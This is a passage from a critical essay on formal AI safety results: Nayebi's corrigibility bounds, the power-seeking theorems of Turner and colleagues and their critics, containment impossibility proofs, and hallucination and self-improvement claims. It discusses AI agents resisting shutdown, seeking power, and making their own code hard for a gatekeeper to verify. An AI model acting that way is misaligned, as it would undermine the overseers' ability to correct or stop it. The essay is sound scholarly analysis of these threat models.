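*C*_Δ weakens the bound further, because at γ = 0.09 the margins barely exceed ε₀. Safety weights of 2.008, 1.002, 1.001 and 1, with a negligible weight on the task, satisfy every condition and give a *C*_Δ of about 255. The probability of failure is then at most about 720 billion times the error, a bound that exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous unless the error is below about 1.4 trillionths. The bound grows linearly with the error but exponentially with the number of rounds, although Nayebi describes the failure probability in the blog post as growing "linearly rather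 than exponentially".

The storeroom robot example has the same problem. At γ = 0.09, a reward in the tenth round counts for about four ten-billionths of one in the first, so an agent can misbehave in the tenth round and still be very nearly optimal overall. If Nayebi had assumed that the agent plans nearly optimally *from each round onwards*, the powers of 1/γ would disappear and the factor for ten rounds would be 10. This assumption is stronger, but it gives a usable bound.

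Theorem 3 also bounds the probability of gradual loss of control. Nayebi measures this loss on a scale from 0, full human control, to 1, none. If the agent never fails in any of the listed ways, the probability that the loss ever exceeds a level λ over *T* rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For λ = 0.9, the bound is 96 per cent for ten rounds and 99.6 per cent for a hundred. Nayebi correctly describes the probability as "strictly bounded away from 1".

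### Net human benefit

Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent need not be useful. If every action is harmful and a careless overseer approves them all, an agent that always asks for permission will still do harm. He therefore assumes *vigilance*, meaning that the overseer switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and *caution*, meaning that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average.

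For a single round, Theorem 2 guarantees a nonnegative benefit as long as the error is at most *g*/(*B* + *g*) divided by the sum of the inverse margins, where *g* is the average value of the task when the agent does not fail. With *B* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the example weights, the guarantee holds for an error of up to about 0.1.

For the many-round case, Nayebi measures the benefit against switching the agent off immediately, and *g* becomes the lowest expected task value in any round where nothing has gone wrong. Theorem 3 guarantees a benefit if the error is no larger than a fraction whose numerator contains (*g* − *B*) and whose denominator is positive. He notes that this is meaningful only when *g* is at least *B*. But *B* is the most the task can be worth, so *g* can't exceed it. The permitted error is therefore zero when *g* equals *B* and negative otherwise.

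The theorem guarantees net human benefit only for an agent that makes no errors and achieves the best possible result in every round. For an error-free agent that achieves half the maximum each time, with *B* = 1 and γ = 0.09, it guarantees only that people end up no more than about 0.55 worse off than if they had switched the agent off immediately. In the abstract, "while still ensuring net human benefit" directly follows the clause about learned rewards and imperfect planning, but over many rounds any such imperfection removes the guarantee.

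The cause is a pessimistic step in the proof, which allows shutdown to be worth as much as the best possible action. If Nayebi had assumed that shutdown is worth nothing, (*g* − *B*) would become *g*, and the proof would tolerate some error. That assumption would be natural in many applications, because people mostly switch machines off to avoid harm.

### Checking an agent that someone has hacked

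The rest of the paper is about agents whose rewards an attacker may have overwritten. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. His proof builds an agent that runs some other program and violates corrigibility only if that program finishes. A program that could always predict violations could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result is correct. In the blog post, Nayebi calls it a simple reduction that may already be folklore, and says he included it because he couldn't find it written down.

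Nayebi then claims that, for a fixed number of steps, a fast randomised test can decide whether an agent has exactly zero probability of misbehaving. The test simulates the agent repeatedly and declares it safe if misbehaviour is rare enough in the sample. This does not prove the claim, because an agent could guess a 100-digit binary password at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its probability of misbehaving is not zero, so it is unsafe by Nayebi's definition, but no realistic number of simulations would reveal it. A fast test that detected every agent of this sort would also quickly solve some of the hardest search problems in computer science, which almost no theorist believes is possible.

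Here both the mathematics and the summary are at fault. The argument supports only a test that separates agents that never misbehave within the chosen number of steps from agents that often do. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor would need about three million clean runs. Nayebi recommends repeated short audits, which are still a good idea, and his proof that nobody can check all agents for all time is a fair argument for them.

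### From the abstract to later papers

Nayebi became more careful about claiming practical use over time. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, he described corrigibility as "now an implementable, auditable, and incrementally improvable design principle". The February version has a similar sentence without "implementable", and he writes in its limitations section that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

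In the October talk he also presented plans for a prototype agent that would write code and use the web. It would wait by default, but a trained classifier would exempt some actions from approval, because "always waiting isn't always desirable" for users. The exemption is reasonable, but Theorem 1 describes an agent that always waits, so the prototype would need a different guarantee. He said it was an open question whether developers could collect enough data to learn the five parts reliably, and whether the agent would still perform well.

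In a talk at the workshop in January 2026, Nayebi said that developers could now quantify the probability of failure, and that whether it was acceptable would depend on the deployment. Developers can quantify it for one round, given a worst-case error. For ten rounds, the theorem gives a number that hardly any deployment could use.

Other researchers have begun to repeat the stronger claim. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the work in one sentence as a framework that "provably satisfies corrigibility criteria", without stating any conditions. But *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as "an unsolved design problem", which is closer to what Nayebi's theorems support. He has shown that, in one round of a well-defined game, a designer can choose rewards that make deference optimal even when the overseer is careless or irrational,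 and that small worst-case errors do little damage.

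## Power-seeking theorems and their title

Nayebi's agent defers because deferring earns the largest part of its reward. Many safety researchers expect an agent without such a reward to resist being switched off, almost regardless of its goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many goals that intelligent agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. He called this *instrumental convergence*.

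Turner's search for a theorem to explain AUP led him to a formal version of Bostrom's idea. Turner, Smith and colleagues presented it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, two years after posting the first draft.

### A fork with an off switch

Suppose the storeroom robot comes to a fork. If it turns left, it switches itself off permanently. If it turns right, it enters a hallway with three rooms and can settle in any one of them, but it can't leave that room afterwards. Each place gives its own reward at every step. The robot maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters.

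If the reward is 10 for being off and 5, 2 and 0 for rooms A, B and C, the robot turns left. Swapping the rewards for being off and room A gives room A the reward of 10, so the robot turns right. Swapping with room B or room C has the same effect. Every assignment of rewards that makes switching off best can therefore be turned into three that make a room best, and no two swaps give the same result. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four endings, 6 make switching off best and 18 make staying on best.

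The proofs in the paper use swaps like these. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every rearrangement of its rewards over the states, and count how many favour each action. By "most reward functions" they mean that, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the action as oppose it. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because it allows ties. If the hallway had only one room, half of the rearrangements would favour each direction, so turning left and turning right would both be optimal for "most" reward functions.

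They define POWER, in the capitals that Turner recommended to Holtman, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s*, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot in the hallway can pick the best of three draws, so its POWER is 3/4.

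### What the environment has to look like

The theorem doesn't cover every fork. Turner and colleagues describe each possible long-run future by the share of time the agent spends in each state. For an agent that maximises average reward, one action tends to be better than another if:

- swapping some pairs of states turns every long-run future available after the worse action into one available after the better action;
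- the futures on the two sides do not overlap, either with each other or with any other future worth choosing.

In the storeroom, swapping "off" with "room A" meets the first condition, and the locked rooms meet the second. Shutdown often meets the conditions because nothing else can happen after it. For agents that discount later rewards, a stricter theorem requires whole paths to match step by step. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries it needs "hard-to-satisfy".

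Turner and colleagues are accurate about this in the abstract, where they write that "certain environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power" and that these symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. In the conclusion, they add that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power", and that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

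The title leaves out these limits, and three of its words have technical meanings. "Tend" refers to a count of rearranged rewards, not to how often real agents do something. "Power" means having good options on average, and an agent "seeks" it merely by moving to a state that has more of it. Even with these meanings, the title is not true in every environment. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time.

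The discussion section also goes further than the theorems. Turner and colleagues imagine a real-world agent that maximises average reward and write that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But the theorem covers a finite, fully observable model, and a physical off button may not produce the symmetry the theorem requires. They were more careful about resources in the published paper, where they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents usually acquire them. In the second draft, they had said a theorem showed this.

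### Forty hours with the paper

In 2021 Turner explained the theorems in an online forum post, and a commenter called Ofer became their most persistent critic. Ofer had spent more than 40 hours reading and discussing the paper, and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions that a reader had to work through to understand its main claim. Ofer objected that the paper gave no reasonably simple description of the environments it covered and no reason to care about that particular set, and advised people not to cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. A prominent critic of such arguments had already read an early draft as formalising instrumental convergence, although Ofer thought survival was the only convergent goal it dealt with.

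Ofer's first counterexample was a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has five stops, the car can wait at any stop or drive on, and the last stop represents shutdown. If the car barely discounts future rewards, its POWER at the first stop is about 5/6, because it can choose the best of five stops. Driving on reduces this to about 4/5. But the best stop is ahead in four out of five rearrangements of the rewards, so most reward functions favour driving on and losing POWER.

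Turner answered that most of these cars would still end up somewhere other than the last stop, which is also true. He then identified the condition that the example violated, which is that the futures available after one choice must not overlap with those available after the other. In the example, the futures available after waiting include all those available after driving on. He admitted that the paper had not stated this condition and said "I agree this needs to be fixed!" The published version states it in a passage about "a fork in the road".

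A second example, Pac-Man, was harder to deal with. Turner and colleagues use the game, with its normal score removed, to show that most reward functions favour avoiding a ghost about to kill the player. Ofer pointed out that this depends on the ghosts moving predictably. The final state records where the ghosts are, so if one of them moves at random, a player who survives now can't be sure of reaching any particular final state. Dying at once leads to one certain final state, and relabelling states can't turn that into the probability distribution over final states that results from staying alive.

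Randomness can make most rearrangements of the rewards favour death. Suppose death leads to ending X for certain, and survival leads to A or B with equal probability. If the three rewards are 0, 9 and 10, survival is worth 5 when X has the 9 and 4.5 when X has the 10, so the player prefers to die in four of the six rearrangements. A real game offers far more choices, and most reward functions may well still favour survival, but the theorem no longer proves that they do. The published paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to meet, but its Pac-Man passage omits this qualification.

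Ofer also objected to the draft's claim that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, arguing that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner explained that he had meant only that most agents would not break the vase immediately, since an agent that waits can still break it later, and the published paper includes the word "immediately".

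Turner agreed that nobody should cite the paper as a proof of a core alignment argument. But he thought the warning was out of date, because he had hedged more carefully than was usual in other work he could recall, and he wrote that "at some point, you're hedging too much."

Turner had a point, since the paper's cautions are prominent and clear. But Ofer was mainly asking for a statement of the theorem's scope, and more hedging would not have provided one. Saying that the paper proves nothing about superintelligence doesn't tell a reader whether the theorem covers Pac-Man. Turner showed that a short description was possible by writing one in his reply to the car example. He was also less guarded in the forum post than in the paper. The post had a section of caveats, but he also wrote that the theory had begun to show why alignment is "so hard by default" and why getting it wrong could be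 disastrous.

### The trouble with optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected more fundamentally that safety researchers should not reason about optimal policies at all. He argued that in any environment like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex, would take infinite computing power to find, and is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he was still confident that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it very well, would not take over the world.

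Turner defended the theorems as a simplified first step. He also argued that they are informative about agents that fall short of the optimum. If most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a reasonably intelligent but imperfect agent can work that out, just as Garry Kasparov would not let a beginner checkmate him in two moves.

This is a good answer to the point about computing power, but it does not address Ngo's other point, that the goals an agent learns may have little to do with the reward functions in the theorem. For example, training might mostly produce agents that follow rules rather than plan towards outcomes. A rule-following agent could earn a high reward in training and have no interest in staying switched on.

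The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcome set *A*, there are *n* rearranged settings that lead to set *B* instead, all of them different. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure *retargetable* from *A* to *B*, and prove that at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*. The storeroom example uses the same argument, with *n* equal to 3. The result is also stronger than the first paper's, in which "most" guaranteed only half.

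The new theorem covers partly observable environments and many imperfect agents, but it is so general that it also applies to agents nobody would describe as seeking anything. A robot that picks one of the four endings at random ends up in a room three times out of four. A robot that always picks the *worst* ending avoids the off switch in 18 of the 24 rearrangements, the same number as one that picks the best. Turner and Tadepalli show that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent choosing the action with the highest immediate reward tends not to start by pressing "down". This is true only because the agent has four other possible first actions.

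"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that its theorem matters because more capable training methods will be more retargetable, meaning easier to point at different goals. This prediction about future technology seems plausible, but it is not part of the proof. The abstract claims only that retargetable training methods "may" eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

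### Turner changes his mind

Turner later wrote of the exchange with Ngo that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that ignoring the objection had made his work much less useful. In May 2023 he added a note to the 2021 forum post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

His reason is that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in practice a reward is a number that determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces what the system has just done. The trained system may come to pursue high reward, or something else that went along with high reward in training. A theorem about agents that maximise reward applies only if training produces that kind of agent.

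Turner said that the first paper made this mistake "super strongly" and that he had since updated it with disclaimers. A footnote in the sequel says that the paper uses "reward function" loosely, and that reward does not ensure that an agent will pursue reward in new situations. He still liked both papers and thought the sequel had a chance of applying to realistic agents.

Turner was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written these two papers, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. The essay mainly argues against the claim that training will probably produce deceptive AIs because there are more possible deceptive AIs than honest ones. It quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about networks that learn to add four-digit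 numbers. Almost all functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers to new sums, so these networks do learn to add even though the same kind of counting implies that they never should.

The reply shows that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. This is an equally strong objection to using the power-seeking theorems to predict what trained systems will do, because the theorems give the number of rearrangements but not how likely training is to produce each one. But it does not show that power-seeking is unlikely. Answering a commenter under the essay, Turner agreed that training an AI at length until it learns to pursue goals on its own "could be a very bad idea", so he was still concerned about the risk even though he had given up an argument for it.

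### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Philosophers came to the theorems from the other end. They started with the argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity, and asked how much of it the mathematics supports. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
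2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would mean a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but according to Thorstad, the theorems mostly concern whether an agent would resist shutdown. Resistance to shutdown matters if an AI is already trying to disempower people, because they can't easily turn it off, but it doesn't show that the AI would try in the first place.

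He also objects to predicting the robot's behavior by counting states. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With ten dreams and three rooms in the storeroom, 10 out of 13 rearrangements would send the robot to Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if the robot would regard all the dreams as much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

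Ofer had made a similar argument in 2021. If the state of the world includes a complete log of the agent's actions, every action leads to equally many distinct futures, and POWER is the same everywhere. Turner replied that the goals people give to agents do not vary at random with the contents of a log. This is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive largely because it seemed to hold without it.

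Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual values by rearranging them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more rearrangements in which he prefers a crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random shuffle.

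Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives. In the forum post, Turner also tried replacing the equal count of reward functions with the more realistic assumption that simpler ones are more likely. A program that computes a reward function favouring shutdown needs only a few extra instructions to swap two rewards, so the power-seeking version can't be much more complex. But under the usual formula, each extra bit of program length halves the probability. If the swap took 15 bits, the argument would guarantee only that power-seeking reward functions are at least 1/32,768 as likely as the others. Turner thought the true figure was far higher but did not prove it.

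In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also objected that such models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to reasons against it. This is less convincing, because an agent can understand that something is wrong and do it anyway, and Thorstad himself says that moral motivation is a separate question from moral understanding. In some of his criticism, he also expects more of the 2021 paper than it offered, since Turner and colleagues said explicitly that they had not proved anything about superintelligent agents. That criticism is fairer when applied to anyone who uses the theorem as a step in the argument for catastrophe.

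Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the general idea with decision theory instead of looking for faults in one theorem. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires chosen at random, and asked which actions she would be more likely than chance to choose. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources or power in the ordinary sense.

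The third bias resembles the theorem, but Gallow denies that more options amount to power. More options can be a burden, because choosing among them takes longer and having them may provoke rivals. And something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he isn't trying to become one. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the delivery.

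Even Gallow's concessions are open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rational agents need not preserve their current goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best defence of instrumental convergence. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems depend too much on particular kinds of reward and environment. He therefore works with general decision trees and agents that maximise expected utility, and finds "an element of truth" in the claim that such agents pursue power. But he also proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank all of an agent's options, so power predicts less than people often assume. For example, if a robot can take one hallway to rooms A and B or another to rooms C and D, we can't say which hallway offers more power until we know which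 rooms the robot likes.

Tarsney argues that it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and the storeroom example helps explain why. Suppose the right-hand hallway also contains an off switch, so that a robot that turns right can still do everything it could have done on the left. In the long run, turning right is then at least as good for *every* reward function, including the robot's actual one. This argument doesn't rely on rearrangements, so it avoids Thorstad's objection about shuffled values. An agent with nearly complete control of its surroundings would be in a similar position, because it could bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

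The defence is limited to comparing what agents can do once they have power. It leaves out the drawbacks of getting it, including any harm to people that the agent cares about. Tarsney does not claim to have vindicated the whole argument for catastrophe, and says he is unsure how much weight to give it.

### How later papers cite the theorem

Turner himself gives one of the broadest restatements. In the abstract of the sequel, he and Tadepalli write that in fully observable environments "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power", without mentioning the symmetry condition. But Ofer's one-way street is fully observable, and most reward functions there favour giving up POWER at the first stop. Many readers will start with the sequel because it is newer and more general, and they will get a stronger version of the 2021 result than the 2021 abstract gives.

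*The Veto Variable* quotes that earlier abstract correctly, including the symmetries. It also cites Krakovna and Kramár's 2023 paper, which extends the analysis to agents that learn a goal consistent with their training. This comes closer to answering Ngo, though it rests on assumptions about which goals are compatible with training. But *The Veto Variable* concludes that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences" because researchers have proved or measured it where they can. The proofs are about mathematical models, and it is still a hypothesis that future superintelligences will seek power. In the same paragraph, *The Veto Variable* says that nobody knows whether trained frontier systems treat shutdown as undesirable, and cites Turner's own warning against reasoning from optimal policies to trained ones.

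## Impossibility theorems and "mathematically proven" headlines

Unlike the power-seeking theorems, which describe what most reward functions favour, an impossibility theorem allows no exceptions. It proves that nothing of a certain kind can exist. Journalists can easily turn such a result into a headline, but the theorem usually rules out something much more specific than the headline describes.

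### Turing and Rice

Many impossibility results about AI safety build on a 1936 proof by Alan Turing. The *halting problem* is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, since one that hasn't finished after a year might still finish tomorrow.

Suppose an algorithm H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program, C, that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. C loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When C is given its own text, H is wrong about C whichever answer it outputs. So H can't exist, and the halting problem is *undecidable*.

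In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering "yes" to at least one input. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, which an algorithm can decide by counting.

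### A program that does harm if another program halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether running a program *R* on an input *D* will harm people. A second function, Control, lets the program run if and only if Harm returns no.

To show that no algorithm can compute Harm, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and input *I* and does two things:

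1. It runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If *T* finishes, it carries out an action that harms people.

HaltHarm therefore hurts someone exactly when *T* halts. Anyone with a perfect Harm algorithm could apply it to HaltHarm to find out whether *T* halts, for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so there is no perfect Harm algorithm. Nayebi's undecidability proof works the same way, with a violation of corrigibility in place of harm.

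The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence. HaltHarm, the program it uses, is two lines long, and the theorem holds for any device that can run arbitrary programs and do damage. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war.

To connect the theorem with superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful action. It concludes that "no single algorithm" can solve every instance of the containment problem. This is true of programs in general, but it does not follow that the problem is unsolvable for each superintelligent machine. For example, a machine could simulate whatever program it receives, delete the result and do nothing else. Such a machine can meet both assumptions, but it never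 performs a harmful action, so the right answer for it is "harmless" on every input.

The paper's definition of containment is also unusually demanding. A control strategy must stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A sealed vault that never opened would fail because it would also block harmless actions. Most people who read the title will assume "contained" just means kept in.

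### From "total containment" to "uncontrollable"

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* has an unqualified title, but in the abstract Alfonseca and colleagues write that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". "Total" is accurate, but readers need the definition to know how much it excludes. The abstract adds that strict containment requires simulating the AI's program, which is "theoretically (and practically) impossible". The 2016 draft had "infeasible" in place of "impossible" in that phrase. The theorem does not show that containment requires simulation. An inspector can sometimes tell that a program is harmless without running it, for example because it has no way to act on anything outside.

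Two of the paper's authors worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, replaced containment with control. It said "theoretical calculations" showed that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". The phrase "no single algorithm" appears only in the last paragraph about the study, just after co-author Iyad Rahwan explains that people might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped. A time limit would deal with that problem, for example by keeping the AI off if the check has not finished within an hour.

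Two trade press articles reused the release's wording. Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) had "Scientists think not" in its headline, and ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) followed six days later. IMDEA Networks, another co-author's institute, ran the same text under a milder headline, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*.

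| | What is supposed to be impossible |
|---|---|
| Theorem | One algorithm that decides correctly, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people |
| Abstract | "Total containment" of a superintelligence |
| Title | Containing a superintelligence |
| Press release | Controlling a superintelligence |
| ProcessOnline's headline | Controlling a superintelligence |

The authors dropped the qualification from the title, and the institute moved it to the end of the press release. Journalists saw the result after these changes and added very little exaggeration of their own.

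### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. If every "crush" command in the storeroom robot's code comes after a check for the supervisor's approval, a careful reader can prove that the robot never crushes a box without approval. Engineers have written such proofs for much larger systems.

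They can also restrict the programs they allow. If every loop has a fixed maximum number of repeats, every program halts, so nobody needs to solve the halting problem. Or they can ask only whether a program halts within a million steps, which they can find out by running it for that long. Halting is also decidable for any isolated computer with finite memory, since it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. But this is little help in practice, because one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

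The most important option for safety is a gatekeeper that refuses any program nobody has proved safe. Given a correct definition of harm, it never lets a harmful program through. It would refuse HaltHarm unless someone proved that *T* runs forever. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is right if refusing a harmless program counts as an error, but this gatekeeper makes no other kind of error.

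Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard undecidable problems are with *busy beavers*, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, about 40 candidates were still unresolved even for machines with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, though this one took 35 years from the discovery of the record-holding machine.

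### Why it could still matter

The best argument for taking the theorem seriously is that refusing to run programs that haven't been proved safe could mean giving up large benefits. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argue that any restriction tight enough for a proof would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people would want it to help with, like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

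An AI that writes and runs its own code would make the problem worse, because the gatekeeper would have to judge new programs constantly, and the AI could deliberately make them hard to judge. For example, *T* in HaltHarm could search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, so the gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture to judge the program. Operators who kept losing useful work because the gatekeeper refused programs would be tempted to relax the rules. They could rely on past experience, as people do with phones, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that past behaviour is as good a guide to a machine that keeps adapting.

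This is a good reason not to wait for a universal safety checker, but it depends on how much useful work a cautious gatekeeper would refuse, which the theorem does not estimate. The operators could also require the AI to supply a proof with each program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a more capable AI should be better at finding them. The harder problem is defining harm to people precisely enough to write it in a programming language, which nobody knows how to do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume this problem away at the start by supposing that people can state a perfectly reliable control strategy in such a language.

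### Hallucination by definition

When a language model makes up a fact, researchers call it a *hallucination*. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the word this way in the introduction to *Hallucination is Inevitable*, but their theorems rely on a different definition. They treat the truth as a computable function *f* that gives one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input.

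The proof resembles Turing's. It starts with a list of all the models, with a separate entry for each stage of training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is chosen to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument works for any list that a computer could generate, including one that contains every model in use today.

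The proof constructs its truth solely to differ from the models' outputs, and nothing connects that truth with the facts people ask about. For any computable truth chosen in advance, the program that computes it is a model that never hallucinates under these definitions.

Xu and colleagues give some real tasks that are too hard for today's models, such as listing every *n*-letter string that can be made from two given letters. For *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, so no model could finish. Under the paper's definition, even the reply "that list is too long to print" would be a hallucination, although the paper later exempts refusals.

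In this case, the paper's own abstract drops the assumption. It first states that models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", which is a real condition. The next sentence extends the result to all real-world models because "the formal world is a part of the real world". The body of the paper is more careful. It limits the claim to models trained only on input-output pairs and describes the main theorem as "inapplicable" to models that get outside knowledge from databases or other tools.

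This exemption does not cover a model with a calculator, which is still a computable function, so the same argument produces a ground truth that the model gets wrong. The model escapes the proof only if it can consult a source that already contains information about that ground truth. The theorem therefore applies to more systems than Xu and colleagues say, though most readers will overestimate what it shows about each one.

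The definition also leaves out how often a model is wrong. A model that answered every question of up to a million words correctly would still count as hallucinating if it failed on a longer one that nobody will ever ask. A 2025 reply to this line of work is titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

Later accounts are inconsistent about the limits of these proofs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the condition that the models operate "within the defined formal world", but then calls hallucination an innate limitation and draws conclusions for real deployments. Voss's *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (2026) reports on a 2025 proof and restricts it to current architectures in the first sentence, but not in the headline. Voss also reports that legal AI tools still hallucinate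 17 to 33 per cent of the time, which is more useful for a lawyer to know than that the rate can't be exactly zero.

### Self-improvement without fresh data

Hector Zenil of King's College London studied what happens when each generation of a language model learns from the output of the one before. In an early version of the work, he concluded that the models degrade if the share of fresh outside data falls to zero. He also called the result "conditional rather than universal", in a passage quoted in Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*. A blogger writing about the work left out the condition in the title "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", which the same article quotes.

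The condition itself later turned out to be too simple, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a retitled version of the paper. In their simplest model, a share α of outside data multiplies the gap between the language model and the outside world by 1 − α. Suppose the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It falls towards zero, but after 99 generations the gap is

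1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100

of its original size, and it keeps shrinking. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half. So a dwindling supply of outside data can still be enough if it dwindles slowly.

Zenil and colleagues now describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", but their subtitle still makes the broad claim that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". They use the term for building and testing explicit programs, equations or rules, including when a neural network does it. According to their abstract, leading AI systems, including Fable and Astra, already incorporate it. Few readers would guess from the subtitle that its claim excludes these systems.

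### A corollary that doesn't follow

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) contains a mathematical mistake. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. In the paper, *x* records an AI system's input, its output and the policy it is supposed to follow.

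Hasan's theorem is that no sound formal system can prove the statement "*x* complies with the policy, and K(*x*) is greater than *n*" once *n* is large enough. The theorem's proof is correct. If a system could prove such a statement, a short program could search through all the system's proofs until it found one, and then print the *x* in it. That program would be a description of *x* much shorter than *n*, which contradicts the claim that K(*x*) is greater than *n*.

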